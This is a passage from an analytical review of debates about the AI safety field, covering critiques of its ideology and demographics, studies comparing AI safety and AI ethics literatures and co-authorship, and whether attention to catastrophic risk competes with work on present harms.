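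Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more sweeping argument in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, a set of seven overlapping ideologies that includes longtermism and effective altruism. They trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the same ideas motivate both the race to build AGI and much of the worry about it. The paper appeared in the same special issue of the journal First Monday as the study by Ahmed and colleagues. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the issue's editors, who think that a few rich industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer-science publications.

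Gebru and Torres document real links between people and texts, but a history of ideas can't establish why a young researcher tests chatbots for deception today. They propose that developers build systems for well-defined tasks instead of AGI, because engineers can test such systems properly. This proposal doesn't depend on the history, so an alignment researcher who supports a pause might agree with it without accepting anything they say about eugenics.

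The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, criticised the agenda itself in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that the technical approach then dominant could not limit the dangers of AI on its own, and that researchers also had to study the institutions and people around a system. For example, a model might follow its owner's instructions perfectly while the owner uses it to monitor employees. They were arguing about what safety requires and did not study who works on it. By 2026 the summit's leaders had moved some way towards this view, since they preferred policy and worried about human takeovers, but they were still thinking mainly of catastrophes.

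At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that the usual explanation of misaligned AI, that its score is incomplete, is also an argument for including more people. The people who write the score can include only what they think of. If none of them has ever needed a wheelchair, they may reward a delivery robot for speed and forget to penalise it for blocking ramps.

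Anthropic has tested part of this idea. Deep Ganguli told the workshop that a model trained on principles the public had helped write online did modestly better on tests of bias than a model trained on principles written by researchers. This is evidence that who helps write the principles can affect the resulting system, but only for bias. Nathan Lambert, another speaker, warned that researchers still don't know how to interpret the results of this kind of training.

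A shared assumption can also mislead a field, whatever its members' sex or politics. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that safety researchers too readily imagine any capable AI as something like an animal, with one point of view and a drive to survive. Animals evolved these traits, but AI systems have no such history. If he is right, much of the field has concentrated on one kind of machine and neglected others. This criticism is more useful than a general complaint about narrowness, because researchers can check whether particular systems behave as the assumption predicts.

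### Origins, neglect and the recruitment pool

The usual reply to the criticism is that the origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. Effective altruists could be right about AI even if they all went to the same few universities. The argument for making safety central rests on premises about machines and incentives, which anyone can examine without knowing who proposed them.

But origins affect how much weight to give to agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors in the 59 leaders' estimates have a correlation of 0.6 because they read the same writers. By the formula for averaging judgments, all 59 together would give less information than two independent estimates. Nobody has measured the real correlation. Still, a reader who wants to know how dangerous AI is would do better to look at the arguments and experiments before counting how many experts agree.

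People could also judge the community by its predictions, as the title of the forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* suggests. A sceptical commenter on the post sees no clear evidence that the movement has changed the course of AI for the better, and notes that films have spread the idea of dangerous machines since 1968. That objection is about the movement's influence rather than its accuracy, since a group can predict a danger correctly without doing much to prevent it.

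Defenders of the narrow focus also point out that hardly anybody else was studying severe risks. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They openly set aside many other safety and social issues. This was a reasonable division of labour when other researchers were covering those issues, and being unrepresentative was little reason for the few people worried about extinction to abandon the subject.

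The reply is weaker now that governments fund safety research and thousands of people publish it. In *JWS's Quick takes*, a June 2024 forum exchange, one participant claimed that AI safety was clearly no longer neglected within effective altruism. Ben Millwood answered that this depends on how much attention the subject should get. If alignment mattered as much as climate change, for example, a conference of effective altruists devoted entirely to AI would be far from enough.

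Concern has also spread beyond the original community. Half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and very few of them can be regulars on LessWrong. Some may have picked up the idea indirectly from people who are, so their agreement isn't fully independent either. But they include many specialists who can judge the technical claims for themselves. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives a political reason to welcome such people, which is that the field may need broader support to achieve its goals.

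People also disagree about whether demographic targets would help. If about four in five suitable computing graduates are men, most of the best candidates will probably be men too, and a small field can't do much about who studied computing ten years earlier. A group of 30 that hired fairly from that pool would have about six women, compared with three at AE Studio's ratio.

 

If the survey is representative, a safety group of 30 people would include three women, twelve fewer than an even balance requires. The low share of women among people who study computing accounts for nine of those twelve, and the field's own recruitment or culture may account for the other three. A safety group could reasonably aim to match that share, but reaching half would require more women to study computing.

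For dangers that threaten everyone, recruiting from a wider range of professions would probably help more. More than 55% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed wanted the field to draw on more disciplines, and several asked for psychologists and behavioural scientists. Recruiting from those professions could also bring in more women, since many of these fields have a higher share of women than computing does.

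### Two overlapping literatures

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for machine learning papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and kept 383 published up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a program misreading a blurred photograph. Only a few papers directly discussed existential risk. Critics often contrast AI safety with AI ethics as if safety researchers studied extinction and ethics researchers studied discrimination. The review tested only the assumption about safety research.

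Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is mostly a continuation of ordinary safety engineering. Their method favours that answer because it includes work such as making image classifiers more robust, done by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers, and leaves out the forums and many of the unreviewed papers where people discuss existential risk. The study is good evidence that "safety" covers many subjects, but weak evidence about the work of the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

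Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider defining AI safety as all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition includes work on discrimination, so there would be no split. Adopting it would not by itself change which papers researchers read or whom they work with.

In a larger comparison, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They took the ethics papers from two conferences, and the safety papers from their earlier review, from 35 organisations and from some individual researchers. One author read each paper's title and abstract and assigned the paper up to three categories of risk.

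Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one side. Ethics papers dealt with environmental inequality, the management of workers by algorithms and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. Safety papers dealt with systems that improve themselves or collude with one another, and with outsiders who tamper with a system's rewards. Safety researchers hardly ever involved members of the public in their studies, which ethics researchers often did. But the two groups also shared several problems and asked different questions about them:

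| Shared problem | Typical question in ethics | Typical question in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Can people understand and challenge a decision? | Can developers monitor and control the model? |
| Poor tests | Do they measure fairness? | Do they measure reliability and misuse? |
| Weak governance | Who is accountable for harm? | Does the system stay reliable? |
| Data that changes after training | Is the system still fair? | Does the system still work? |

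The abstracts have also become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI writing tools may have made writing styles more similar. Both groups also now write about language models, which would give them a common vocabulary even if their aims had grown no closer. The overlap in subjects may also be slightly overstated, because a paper on alignment presented at an ethics conference was counted as ethics.

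### Who works with whom

AI safety and AI ethics researchers share some problems but mostly write papers with others in their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. If researchers had chosen co-authors regardless of subject, the figure would have been about 51%.

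Roytburg and Miller describe these collaborators as working exclusively on one subject, but that can't be true of everyone they counted. Co-authors share their paper's subject, so someone who has published only on safety can't have written a paper with someone who has published only on ethics. The other 16.9% of collaborations must therefore involve people who have published on both, whom the calculation apparently assigned to one subject.

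Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published on both safety and ethics, 27% only on safety, and 22% only on ethics. The 51% overstates how many people work on both, because someone with ten safety papers counts as mixed if just one of them contains a fairness keyword. The 83.1% probably overstates the separation, because Roytburg and Miller used the same papers to decide who collaborated and which side each person was on. For example, two colleagues who write only with each other will always be placed on the same side.

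Roytburg and Miller's other measures show a smaller gap. A safety researcher can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were random. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two groups, compared with 53% with random labels, so most of this dependence on a few people is a feature of AI research in general. Safety and ethics researchers do tend to work apart, but Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" is too strong for this evidence.

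### Competition for attention

None of these studies shows whether attention to severe risks takes money or staff away from work on present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think funding strongly influences the divide, but they did not study funding. Ahmed and colleagues describe only one of the two communities.

Conference papers show no sign that safety has displaced ethics. In Silva's count, ethics kept its share of papers while safety's share rose steeply. Because the conferences grew, the number of ethics papers also rose a great deal. A count of papers can't rule out that ethics would have grown even faster without competition from safety.

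Worrying about one danger from AI doesn't seem to make the public worry less about others. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. These participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. Institutions still face a trade-off, however, because a regulator that hires a weapons specialist has less money left for a discrimination lawyer.

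Institutions sometimes choose between studying severe risks and studying harms such as bias. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That decision narrowed the institute's work to severe risks, but the government's politics may explain it better than pressure from safety researchers. Lazar and Nelson also noted in 2023 that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Those companies were cutting many other jobs at the time, so the two decisions may have had little to do with each other.

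To test this properly, researchers could record grants and posts for work on AI ethics and on severe risks in several countries. They could then check whether those for ethics fell after a government or large donor began to fund work on severe risks, compared with countries where no such funding had begun.
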